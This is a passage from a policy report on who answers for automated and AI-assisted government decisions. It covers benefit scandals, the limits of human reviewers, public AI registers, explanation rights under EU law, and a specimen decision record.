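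Officials can also openly cite a model as an authority. The Point reports that a Tasmanian minister supported a luxury hotel's bid for special planning status because of the jobs its developer promised. When the state treasury doubted the job figures, planning officials replied that they had judged them "reasonable" after using Copilot. Copilot had no special knowledge of the hotel, but the officials could use its approval to answer the treasury's doubts.

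### The school in Minab

A US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began on 28 February 2026, and responsibility for it is still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. The competing explanations may all be partly right, since a system can pass on an outdated database entry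 and a person can approve it without checking. The public also does not know who was responsible for keeping the database up to date.

### Did blaming the machine work?

The three older cases are the easiest to compare, because their inquiries and lawsuits are largely complete.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning system? | No | Yes, to select cases for checks | No |
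| Who chose the harmful rule? | Officials devised it and Cabinet approved it | Parliament passed the law, and officials and judges read it harshly | The agency, with its contractors |
| Main public defence | Nothing had changed, and the debts were real | The law allowed no alternative | The victims had sued too late and had no right to damages |
| Penalties for individuals | Reprimands, fines and demotions for a few officials | Ministers resigned | The director lost her post |
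| Who paid the victims? | The federal government | The national government | The state government |

In all three cases, the people in charge defended themselves more by treating the system's results as correct than by saying that the computer had made a mistake. Blaming the computer is risky while the system is still running, because critics can reply that it should be switched off. A debt notice with an exact sum looked like the product of an investigation, and the recipient had to prove otherwise. Hiding behind the machine's authority in this way worked for a while. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers reported its faults, and MiDAS made automated fraud findings for nearly two years.

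Pointing to the software stopped working as a defence once a court or inquiry asked what evidence supported its results. By then, senior people had other defences that didn't depend on software, such as misleading advice, a strict law or a missed deadline. These protected individuals fairly well but did little for governments, which paid out large sums in all three cases. No official went to prison, and most of those involved kept their careers or left with their pensions.

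Officials have been more willing to blame the machine when it is a language model, but this has not helped them much. Guildford lost his job, and the US government lost its case over the grants. These outcomes fit the Dutch survey experiment in which people held a public body just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated. However, these cases are known because the excuse failed. If a housing agency tells a tenant that the system made an error, and she accepts that and pays, the case will never reach an inquiry.

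## Does a human reviewer keep the decision in human hands?

Governments that worry about automated decisions usually promise a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or approves a system's output before it takes effect. The reviewer is supposed to catch the system's mistakes and give courts an official to question about the decision. A reviewer who merely signs off on the output can formally provide that official while catching few mistakes. When Michigan's unemployment agency checked its old fraud findings, many were wrong even among those that staff had helped to make.

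### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a language model drafts the refusal in the housing case and counts the brother's payments as regular. To review the draft properly, a caseworker needs the bank statements as well as the model's summary, and enough time to read the statements. She has to know what "regular" means in the regulation. She also needs the authority to grant the allowance even though the draft refuses it, and she must be able to do so without missing her daily target or getting a bad appraisal.

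A human reviewer needs more than formal powers to oversee decisions effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) includes self-control and suitable intentions among its conditions for effective oversight, alongside access to the facts and power over the result. A tired caseworker may have all the documents and powers she needs and still approve the last refusal of the day without reading it.

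Agencies often buy these systems to reduce staff time, but time is what a reviewer needs most. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that habit weakens review further. In his research, people came to rely more on tools that gave them direct answers, and were then less able to notice even obvious errors. A trial in an office's first week with a new system could therefore overstate how careful its reviewers will be a year later.

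### Six hundred cases a day

Suppose five reviewers handle 600 cases in a seven-hour day. Each has 120 cases, which leaves 3.5 minutes per case if they take no breaks. The AI system is wrong in 30 of the 600 cases, and the reviewers catch 40% of those errors. They correct 12 and sign off on the other 18.

The 40% figure is invented, but it is not unusually low. In the organisation-chart experiment, one group of managers caught only about 30% of the planted errors.

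Reviewers can also add mistakes. The system was right in 570 cases, and if the reviewers wrongly overturn 12 of those, about 2%, the day ends with 30 wrong decisions, the same number as without review. The agency has paid for 35 hours of work that only changed which claimants receive a wrong decision.

A manager might not notice, because the reviewers overturned 24 outputs, close to the 30 that perfect reviewers would have overturned. Slipping cases with known errors into the queue is a better test than counting overturned outputs. If reviewers catch 40 out of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 30% and 50% of errors overall. An agency that has never run such a test does not know how well its reviewers catch errors.

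### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can make a reviewer follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. An agency can reduce the difference in effort, for instance by making approving a suggestion take as many clicks as rejecting it.

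Evidence from the public sector is less uniform. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants respectively, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. However, the experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, and people may trust both too much.

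The second experiment did find selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

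Other experiments also suggest that reviewers favour advice they already agree with. Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime-prediction system followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Explanations of the advice made no difference to their trust. Relying on intuition is reassuring when the officer is right and the system is wrong, but it leads the officer to reject good advice when the system is right.

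Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the system was fair or biased. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house policy team, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

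Selective adherence would be hard to see in any single file at a benefits office. A caseworker who distrusts foreign claimants might accept a high fraud score for one of them but look for an innocent explanation when a claimant with a familiar surname gets the same score. Each decision would come with a plausible reason, so the pattern would show up only in a comparison across many claimants.

Reviewers do sometimes catch a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a recommendation when a fault had made the risk score wrong. The staff handled the calls reporting possible neglect, so they had information that did not depend on the score. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of a claim has no such independent information. Training or selection may also help, since *What is Human in Judgment?*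 (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public did.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Most of those studies used scores or simple recommendations. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of advice a language model gives. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had fixed in advance.

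| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbots clearly helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on easy questions by roughly two-thirds. Caseworkers working alone answered those questions correctly about 75% of the time, so many apparently abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own.

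They also rejected good advice. Caseworkers who used the best chatbots scored 76%, but would have scored at least 96% if they had copied every suggestion. Caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. This is a more basic problem than automation bias, because telling reviewers to be more sceptical would make them reject more good suggestions along with the bad ones.

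The caseworkers were asked not to look anything up, and took a median of about 37 seconds per question. An official who could consult the regulations and the claimant's documents might do much better. Gosciak and colleagues recommend testing chatbots that quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can check it. This only works if caseworkers have time to read the passage.

Language models can free up some of that time. Walsh and Nugent (2025) ran a preregistered experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, where they work. On a document comprehension task, human judges scored the answers of the group using generative AI 17% higher than those of a control group, and the AI group's completion time was 34% better. The experiment also included a data analysis task, which left the overall evidence mixed. An agency could use the hours it saves for checking, or it could cut jobs.

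Some reviewers may also use a language model without telling anyone. A study of eight public administrations in the EU by the Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, found, based on 31 interviews, that civil servants often experiment with commercial tools outside official channels. If a reviewer with 120 cases to clear pastes each file into a chatbot and copies the verdict, the records will show a human check that never took place. The chatbot's verdict may also be influenced by the output of the system it is checking. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI checker's verdict even when the checker could inspect the evidence directly.

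### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He argued that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

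As with Germany's section 35a, agencies can get round a rule against solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Giving that official real discretion may not help, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight precisely. According to Green, they seemed to expect reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust wrong output more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

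Green traces these failures to a contradiction. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials, but then ask the same officials to spot the bad predictions. Like Matthias's doubts about expert checkers, this objection applies more strongly to a visa score than to a letter, because a caseworker can read the documents the letter is based on.

His second criticism is that the promise of review makes a poor system seem safe to adopt and gives agencies someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but he was also partly a moral crumple zone for the people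 who had bought and kept the system.

Green may go too far in treating the average result as decisive. If reviewers correct 12 errors, miss 18 and add none, 12 more people receive the right decision, and the reviewers are worth having. But his evidence justifies his demand that an agency show its reviewers can do the job before it relies on them.

### What the law counts as human involvement

European data protection authorities have tried to close the loophole Green describes. In joint guidance from 2018, they said that human involvement in an automated decision must be more than "a token gesture" for an agency to avoid the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions.

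Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. But *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law still neglects the quality of their oversight. The law doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

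Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In Britain, by contrast, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it easier to use solely automated decisions. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that people would keep the old right to avoid such decisions only where special category data was involved, such as data about health or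 ethnicity. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

The ICO published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code. According to a summary published by Chambers, a legal directory, a person must be actively and genuinely involved, able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and authorised to change the outcome. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply the idea of human involvement inconsistently. *Humans in the lead* (2026), which the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should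 also be timely and competent.

The five reviewers in the example see each case before the decision takes effect and may change it, so the agency could argue that it passes the British test. A claimant could reply that 3.5 minutes per case is too short for meaningful involvement, and the Act does not settle the question. A solely automated decision would give her specific safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the hurried review counts as meaningful, she loses those safeguards and could be worse off than if the agency had openly automated the decision, although LOTI points out that other laws may still require review and transparency.

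### "Untenable"

Some officials doubt that their agencies can still afford human reviewers. At a Washington conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said cutbacks had left the department without the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop, so AI tools would have to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to have "minimal privileges" and would let them run alone only under a good risk management framework with continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

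Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, by contrast, favoured keeping humans in the loop because he thought AI posed a real threat to security. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, in that "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Both men were speaking mainly about computer security, and Rojas's controls suit that purpose. Limiting an agent's privileges limits the damage it can do to a network, but an agent that needs only one privilege, to refuse housing claims, can still refuse the wrong people without triggering a security alarm. Phogat is right that responsibility stays with the agency, but this does not answer Rojas's point about staff. If an agency keeps the rule but loses staff, reviewers will have even less than 3.5 minutes for each case.

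### Other ways to spend the same hours

An agency with five reviewers could send them only the doubtful cases, or have them audit a random sample in depth, instead of spreading them over all 600 cases. The table compares a day of each approach, assuming that reviewers catch 80% of errors with 21 minutes per case and all errors with 50 minutes.

| Use of the 35 hours | Cases read | Minutes per case | Errors corrected |
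|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 600 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Review doubtful cases | 100 | 21 | 16 if those cases contain 20 of the errors; about 6 if they contain 8 |
| Audit a random sample | 42 | 50 | About 2 |

Reviewing only doubtful cases works well if the cases the system flags contain enough of its errors. In this example, at least 15 of the 30 errors must be among the 100 flagged cases, or the agency would do as well by reviewing everything. A language model's fluently worded mistakes may not be flagged. Someone also has to choose what counts as doubtful, as with the threshold for a fraud score.

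A random audit corrects few errors on the day, but it measures the error rate of the whole system. After 20 working days the reviewers would have read 840 cases and found about 42 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. If 25 of the 42 came from one bad rule, the agency could fix the rule and reopen every case it affected. Reviewers who hurry through individual cases under that rule might never question it. An audit would probably have exposed Robodebt's averaging within days, provided the auditors checked the debts against payslips and the law, and managers wanted to know what they found.

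The agency can also combine the two methods so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. If it reserved 20 of the 100 longer reviews for cases chosen at random from those the system classified as routine, it could estimate how many errors its sorting missed.

System-level control starts before there are any cases to review. Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain approval after public review. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes approving each system for a specified use, so that an agency would have to apply again to use it for something else. It also proposes regular audits, compulsory incident reports, and expiry dates for high-risk systems. These later checks would address the lack of oversight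 after approval that Schmitz and colleagues found at German agencies.

These controls suit rules that apply to everyone in the same way, like the income ceiling. They cannot establish that the woman's brother was paying for a broken boiler and did not intend to continue. For a judgement like that, the agency could have the caseworker read the file and record a provisional decision before she sees the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved the results of people working with algorithms. Reviewing a claim this way takes longer than 3.5 minutes, so the agency could do this only for some claims. For the rest, the official who authorised the system would have to answer for refusals that no caseworker had read.

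## What has to be disclosed for a decision to be traced to someone?

People outside an agency can question the official who authorised a system only if they can find out who that official is. Governments tell the public which systems they use, tell an affected person why a system produced a result, and give courts and auditors records, code and test results. An agency can do all of this without revealing who made any of the decisions behind a system. In the housing case, a public register might list an income calculator. A letter might explain that the calculator counted the brother's payments as regular because there were at least three in six months, and a court might read the line of code that contains this rule. After all these disclosures, people outside the agency would still not know who set the minimum at three payments.

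### What public registers contain

In April 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget published an inventory of 3,611 uses of AI at federal agencies. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory. About half of the listed uses were in operation or being piloted, and most of the others were still in development.

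The total number of disclosed uses is a poor guide to how much AI the government uses. Government Executive reported that the total grew 105% in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* used a higher figure for 2024. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

Agencies also judge for themselves which uses are high-impact, and the test is whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they were of kinds presumed to be, and many gave this test as the reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of the process at all. Under the present test, a benefits agency could argue that a fraud score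 is not a principal basis for its refusals because an official signs each one, even if the official almost never overrules the score.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field on the reporting form. Agencies give a system's purpose, its supplier and an email address, which they may replace with a general mailbox in the public version. The form has no field for a responsible official. Agencies may also report common commercial uses, including drafting documents, as a group. If caseworkers used a language model to draft refusals, the public might learn only that someone at the agency uses AI to write first drafts, unless the agency classed the use as high-impact.

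Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a system, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. A citizen could therefore find out which office decided to skip a test, but not which office set a threshold at 0.25.

Many fields are also blank. Agencies are supposed to state whether people can appeal the result of a fully deployed high-impact system. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally, found an appeal process listed for only 16 of the 445 high-impact systems. Some of the others were not yet fully deployed, and a blank field does not prove that no appeal exists.

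Britain's register is much shorter but comes closer to identifying someone. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) requires a public body to state which team is responsible for a tool and give the job title of its "senior responsible owner". A parliamentary committee can use that title to find out who held the post on a given date. But the owner of a tool may not have chosen its rules, and the field for alternatives that officials considered is optional.

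By spring 2026 the British register held 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. Central departments and many of their agencies must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every such tool that departments had identified by that March. Publication is only recommended for the wider public sector, including local councils. Enforcement is also mild. A department seeking approval for technology spending may have to explain how it will comply, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will not automatically lead to rejection.

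Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that the British public sector has signed more than 1,500 AI contracts, worth £3.35 billion. The difference between 1,500 and 125 suggests that AI may have been involved in a decision even if a search of the register finds nothing. It does not measure how many public bodies are breaking the rules, because many of the contracts are probably for tools that the publication duty does not cover.

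The Dutch Algorithm Register held about 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Of these, 41 described high-risk AI systems and 653 described other "impactful" algorithms. Many municipalities had published nothing. In mid-2025 the tax administration counted 84 impactful algorithms and had published 35 descriptions, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The benefits agency, whose predecessor within the tax administration financially ruined thousands of parents, was due to publish its descriptions in 2026.

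Entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register name the organisation and give a contact address, but they don't name an official. The *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2024), the interior ministry's guide to the register's fields, says internal registers probably also need to record who is responsible. When the ministry wrote the guide, no law required any of the fields. In April 2026, the register listed a high-risk recruitment system that was already in use, but the field for its impact assessment was empty.

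The Dutch form has a useful field where an organisation justifies using the algorithm. In its sample answer, the ministry argues that using cars to scan number plates for unpaid parking justifies a higher risk of wrongful fines, because the cars check more vehicles than inspectors could and free staff for other work. An official should have to defend a trade-off like this, but a reader who disagrees with it has only a general address to write to.

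| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in 2026 | 3,611 | 125 | About 1,450 |
| Main gaps | Defence and intelligence; many blank safeguard fields | Most of the public sector outside central government | Many municipalities; empty fields |
| Who is identified as responsible? | Agency and bureau | Organisation, team and job title of the owner | Organisation |

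Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a general statement about their use of AI. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reports that many are hard to find or uninformative.

### Explaining a result to the person it affects

A register describes a system in general, so the woman in the housing case cannot learn from it why she was refused. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

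A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and the case went to the Court of Justice.

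The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company could not meet this obligation by sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

In the housing case, such an explanation could be short: "Your brother sent you money in four of the last six months. If he had done so in only two, you would have qualified." This would tell the woman what to challenge. She could check both facts against her bank statements, and she could argue that the money was for a broken boiler and was not regular support. But the ruling does not require the agency to reveal who chose the three-payment rule, so she would not know who should defend it.

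This right covers solely automated decisions, which can include a score if the official who receives it relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when an official takes part in the decision. Someone whose health, safety or fundamental rights are harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using the system to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it. Learning the AI's role could be valuable to a benefits claimant, because the agency would have to say whether the system drafted her refusal, scored her claim or decided the matter outright. A false answer could embarrass the agency in court.

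Claimants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though the start date is not entirely clear. The chapter that contains it began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the postponed rules for high-risk benefits systems do not apply until December 2027.

### When an explanation makes a bad decision more convincing

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether explaining decisions made with an algorithm increases trust, using one scenario about a refused visa and another about suspected welfare fraud. Giving people the reasons for the result affected their trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection, and some of the effect extended to the official who used the algorithm. But the results differed between the two scenarios, so an agency cannot assume that explaining its decisions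 will always increase trust.

Higher trust would be undesirable if the decision were wrong. In a small 2019 laboratory study, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people recommendations from a prototype nutrition app. Explanations that conveyed no real information seemed to produce about as much trust as genuine ones. A benefits agency could exploit this, perhaps unintentionally, by having a language model write a courteous paragraph for every refusal.

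Explanations should be easy to check. The woman will notice certain mistakes in a letter that gives the brother's four payments and the limit of three, but not in one that refers to "a full assessment of your circumstances". CK had reason to doubt her explanation because it was so favourable. If it had described a plausible weakness in her finances, she would have found a mistake much harder to detect.

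Some checks need information that the claimant cannot have. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that she could check her own. Those scores could contain other people's personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company concerned about disclosing such data must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the claimant may see.

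### BOSCO and the right to see code

Electricity suppliers in Spain use a government program called BOSCO to check whether households qualify for a discount on their bills. Errors in the program's configuration affected thousands of vulnerable people. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything but the code, and two courts upheld the order.

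*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the Supreme Court's judgment, explains why the second of those courts had refused. That court held that the state owned intellectual property in its software just as a company would. It also accepted a government expert's warning that attackers could study the code, find an unknown flaw and reach tax records or data on victims of gender violence. It agreed with the government that BOSCO was only a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure, and that courts could still review the decisions it led to.

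A household can appeal against its own refusal, but it may not know that the program has misapplied the law, and a judge who hears one appeal sees only one result. Someone who reads the code can find an error that affects every household in the same position, including those that never appeal.

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court weighed these interests and ruled that the ministry had to provide the code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, not just a principle of good government. Civio had also asked, in case it lost, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. That option could be useful elsewhere, because an agency could release the conditions for a benefit without exposing the code that connects to its tax database.

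The trade-secret defence is stronger when a private supplier owns the code and sells it to other customers, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria limits it even then. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A regulator or court has to examine the alleged secret and balance the interests in each case. A housing agency's supplier could therefore keep its model from competitors, but would have to show it to a judge who needs it to decide how much the claimant may know.

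A more practical objection is that most citizens can't read code. Few people who receive the electricity discount could read BOSCO's, but a group like Civio can read it for them and publish what it finds, much as auditors read government accounts for most taxpayers. The objection is stronger for a neural network, because its code and numerical values may not reveal a rule that anyone can compare with the law. Test results are more useful for such systems. For example, an auditor could submit 1,000 invented claims with known correct answers and count the mistakes. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that audits include expert technical evidence for people who challenge a decision in court.

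Code, like a system's logs, shows more about the rule than about who approved it. A version history might show which programmer added the three-payment rule and when, but the programmer may have been following a policy manager's emailed instructions. The Robodebt inquiry had to rely on memos, legal advice and testimony to find out who had approved income averaging.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

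Officials often resist disclosure because they fear people will game the system. If the housing agency published its three-payment rule, the brother could send £400 twice instead of £200 four times, and the woman would get the allowance. His support would total £800 either way, so the rule is badly designed. The agency could count the total over six months instead. In any case, the conditions for a benefit are part of the law, and people are entitled to know them.

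Fraud indicators are different, because a fraudster who knows which details raise a score can change them. The Dutch justice ministry sometimes leaves information out of the public register when publishing it would harm investigations, but organisations that do so must keep an internal record, according to another document from the Tweede Kamer. This is a reasonable compromise if courts and auditors can see that record. The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies withhold details that the law protects, but tells them to publish the rest. It forbids them to keep a system secret to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

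None of this justifies keeping the responsible office secret. A fraudster gains nothing from learning that the director of fraud prevention approved the threshold.

### A specimen decision record

Logius' *Algemene inleiding Logboek Dataverwerking*, a Dutch government standard for logging how agencies process data, already covers some of what a decision record needs. It has fields for the legal basis, the purpose, the version of a resource, and the start and end times of an operation. The record would also need to include the choices people made. The example below is for a version of the housing case in which a model scores the claim, a program applies the income rule, and a caseworker reviews the draft refusal.

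| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Housing allowance refused | Claimant, courts and auditors |
| Rule | Income limit of £1,800 a month, including regular support from relatives | Everyone |
| Interpretation | "Regular" means payments in at least three of the last six months. Approved by the head of housing policy on 3 March; signed note lists the alternatives | Everyone |
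| Data | Pay of £1,650 a month; £200 from her brother in four of six months | Claimant, courts and auditors |
| System versions | Income calculator 4.2; fraud model 2.1; language model and instructions used for the letter | Courts and auditors; the public register lists the systems |
| Score and threshold | Score 0.31; full check above 0.25. Approved by the director of fraud prevention, who expected it to flag 4,300 honest people a year | Courts and auditors; the approving office is public |
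| Reviewer | Caseworker 0417 opened the bank statements, spent 11 minutes on the file and could have granted the claim | Courts and auditors; the claimant learns that a person reviewed it |
| Decision owner | Director of housing benefits | Everyone |

Software could fill in most of this automatically. Officials would have to write the notes on the three-payment rule and the threshold only once, and every claim decided under them could link to those notes. The interpretation and the threshold should have separate entries because different people approved them, and the decision owner may have approved neither. The owner still has to answer for the refusal, but a tribunal that wants to know why the agency chose three payments can call the head of housing policy.

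The caseworker's identity is not public, because journalists and angry claimants might otherwise blame her for a rule she could not change. A tribunal can find out who she is and ask whether she had time to consider the brother's payments, and the record would show if she had 3.5 minutes instead of 11.

An agency could still fill in every field and name as decision owner a director who has never looked at the rule. To check for this, an auditor could pick 50 records at random and ask each decision owner to explain the result to someone who has not seen the file. An owner who cannot do so, even after reading the linked notes, should not be refusing claims under that rule.

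## What lets a person challenge and overturn an automated decision?

A decision record helps a claimant only if the agency shows her the relevant parts and someone is required to act when she finds a mistake. This matters most for debts, because an agency can start taking money back while the claimant is still trying to find out why.

### One wrong debt, two agencies

Suppose the woman in the housing case wins her argument about her brother's payments and starts to receive £250 a month. Her employer then changes its payroll software and accidentally reports six months of her wages a second time, under a new reference number. The housing agency's program treats the duplicates as wages from a second job. It calculates that her income was £3,300 a month, above the £1,800 ceiling, instead of £1,650, and that she must repay the £1,500 she received over those six months.

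An agency with poor procedures tells a tenant in two sentences that she owes £1,500 and that it will deduct £75 a month from her allowance, starting with the next payment. It does not say which months or wages the debt is based on. When she phones, the person who answers can see only the total. She can send payslips from her job, but no document can prove that she has no other job. Ten months later a tribunal cancels the debt because the agency cannot explain it. By then she has repaid £750 and is behind with her rent. About 2,000 other tenants whose employers bought the same payroll software are still repaying debts.

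An agency with good procedures could run the same faulty program, but it would write to her before deducting anything. The letter would list both wages for each month with the employer's name beside them, so she would see the mistake at once. It would also name the director of housing benefits as the decision owner, and deductions could not start while her objection was open. An official with the power to cancel the debt would do so after phoning her employer. Staff would then search for other tenants with two identical wages from one employer and cancel those debts too.

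### Reasons that reveal the mistake

Due process is the American constitutional guarantee that government will follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a job or a benefit. It normally requires notice of the reasons and a chance to be heard. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that software was undermining both. Colorado's benefits system, for example, had applied unlawful income limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. The system kept no record of the facts and rules it used at each step.

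Citron's main remedy was an audit trail that records the facts of a case and the rule the system applied at every step. An agency could use this trail to produce the itemised letter automatically, at little extra cost per case. She also wanted vendors to publish their code and independent experts to write test cases for agencies to run before launch and whenever policy changed. A test case about a worker whose employer changes its payroll reference would have exposed the error in the housing agency's program.

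Technological due process is a scholar's proposal, not a legal rule, but American courts have enforced the basic duty to give reasons. Idaho's health department used software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities living outside institutions. The program started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each recorded need. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. Recipients sued over reduced budgets in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the judge had already rejected the department's notices because they did not explain the reductions, and an appeals court had agreed in 2015.

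### The right to check the calculation

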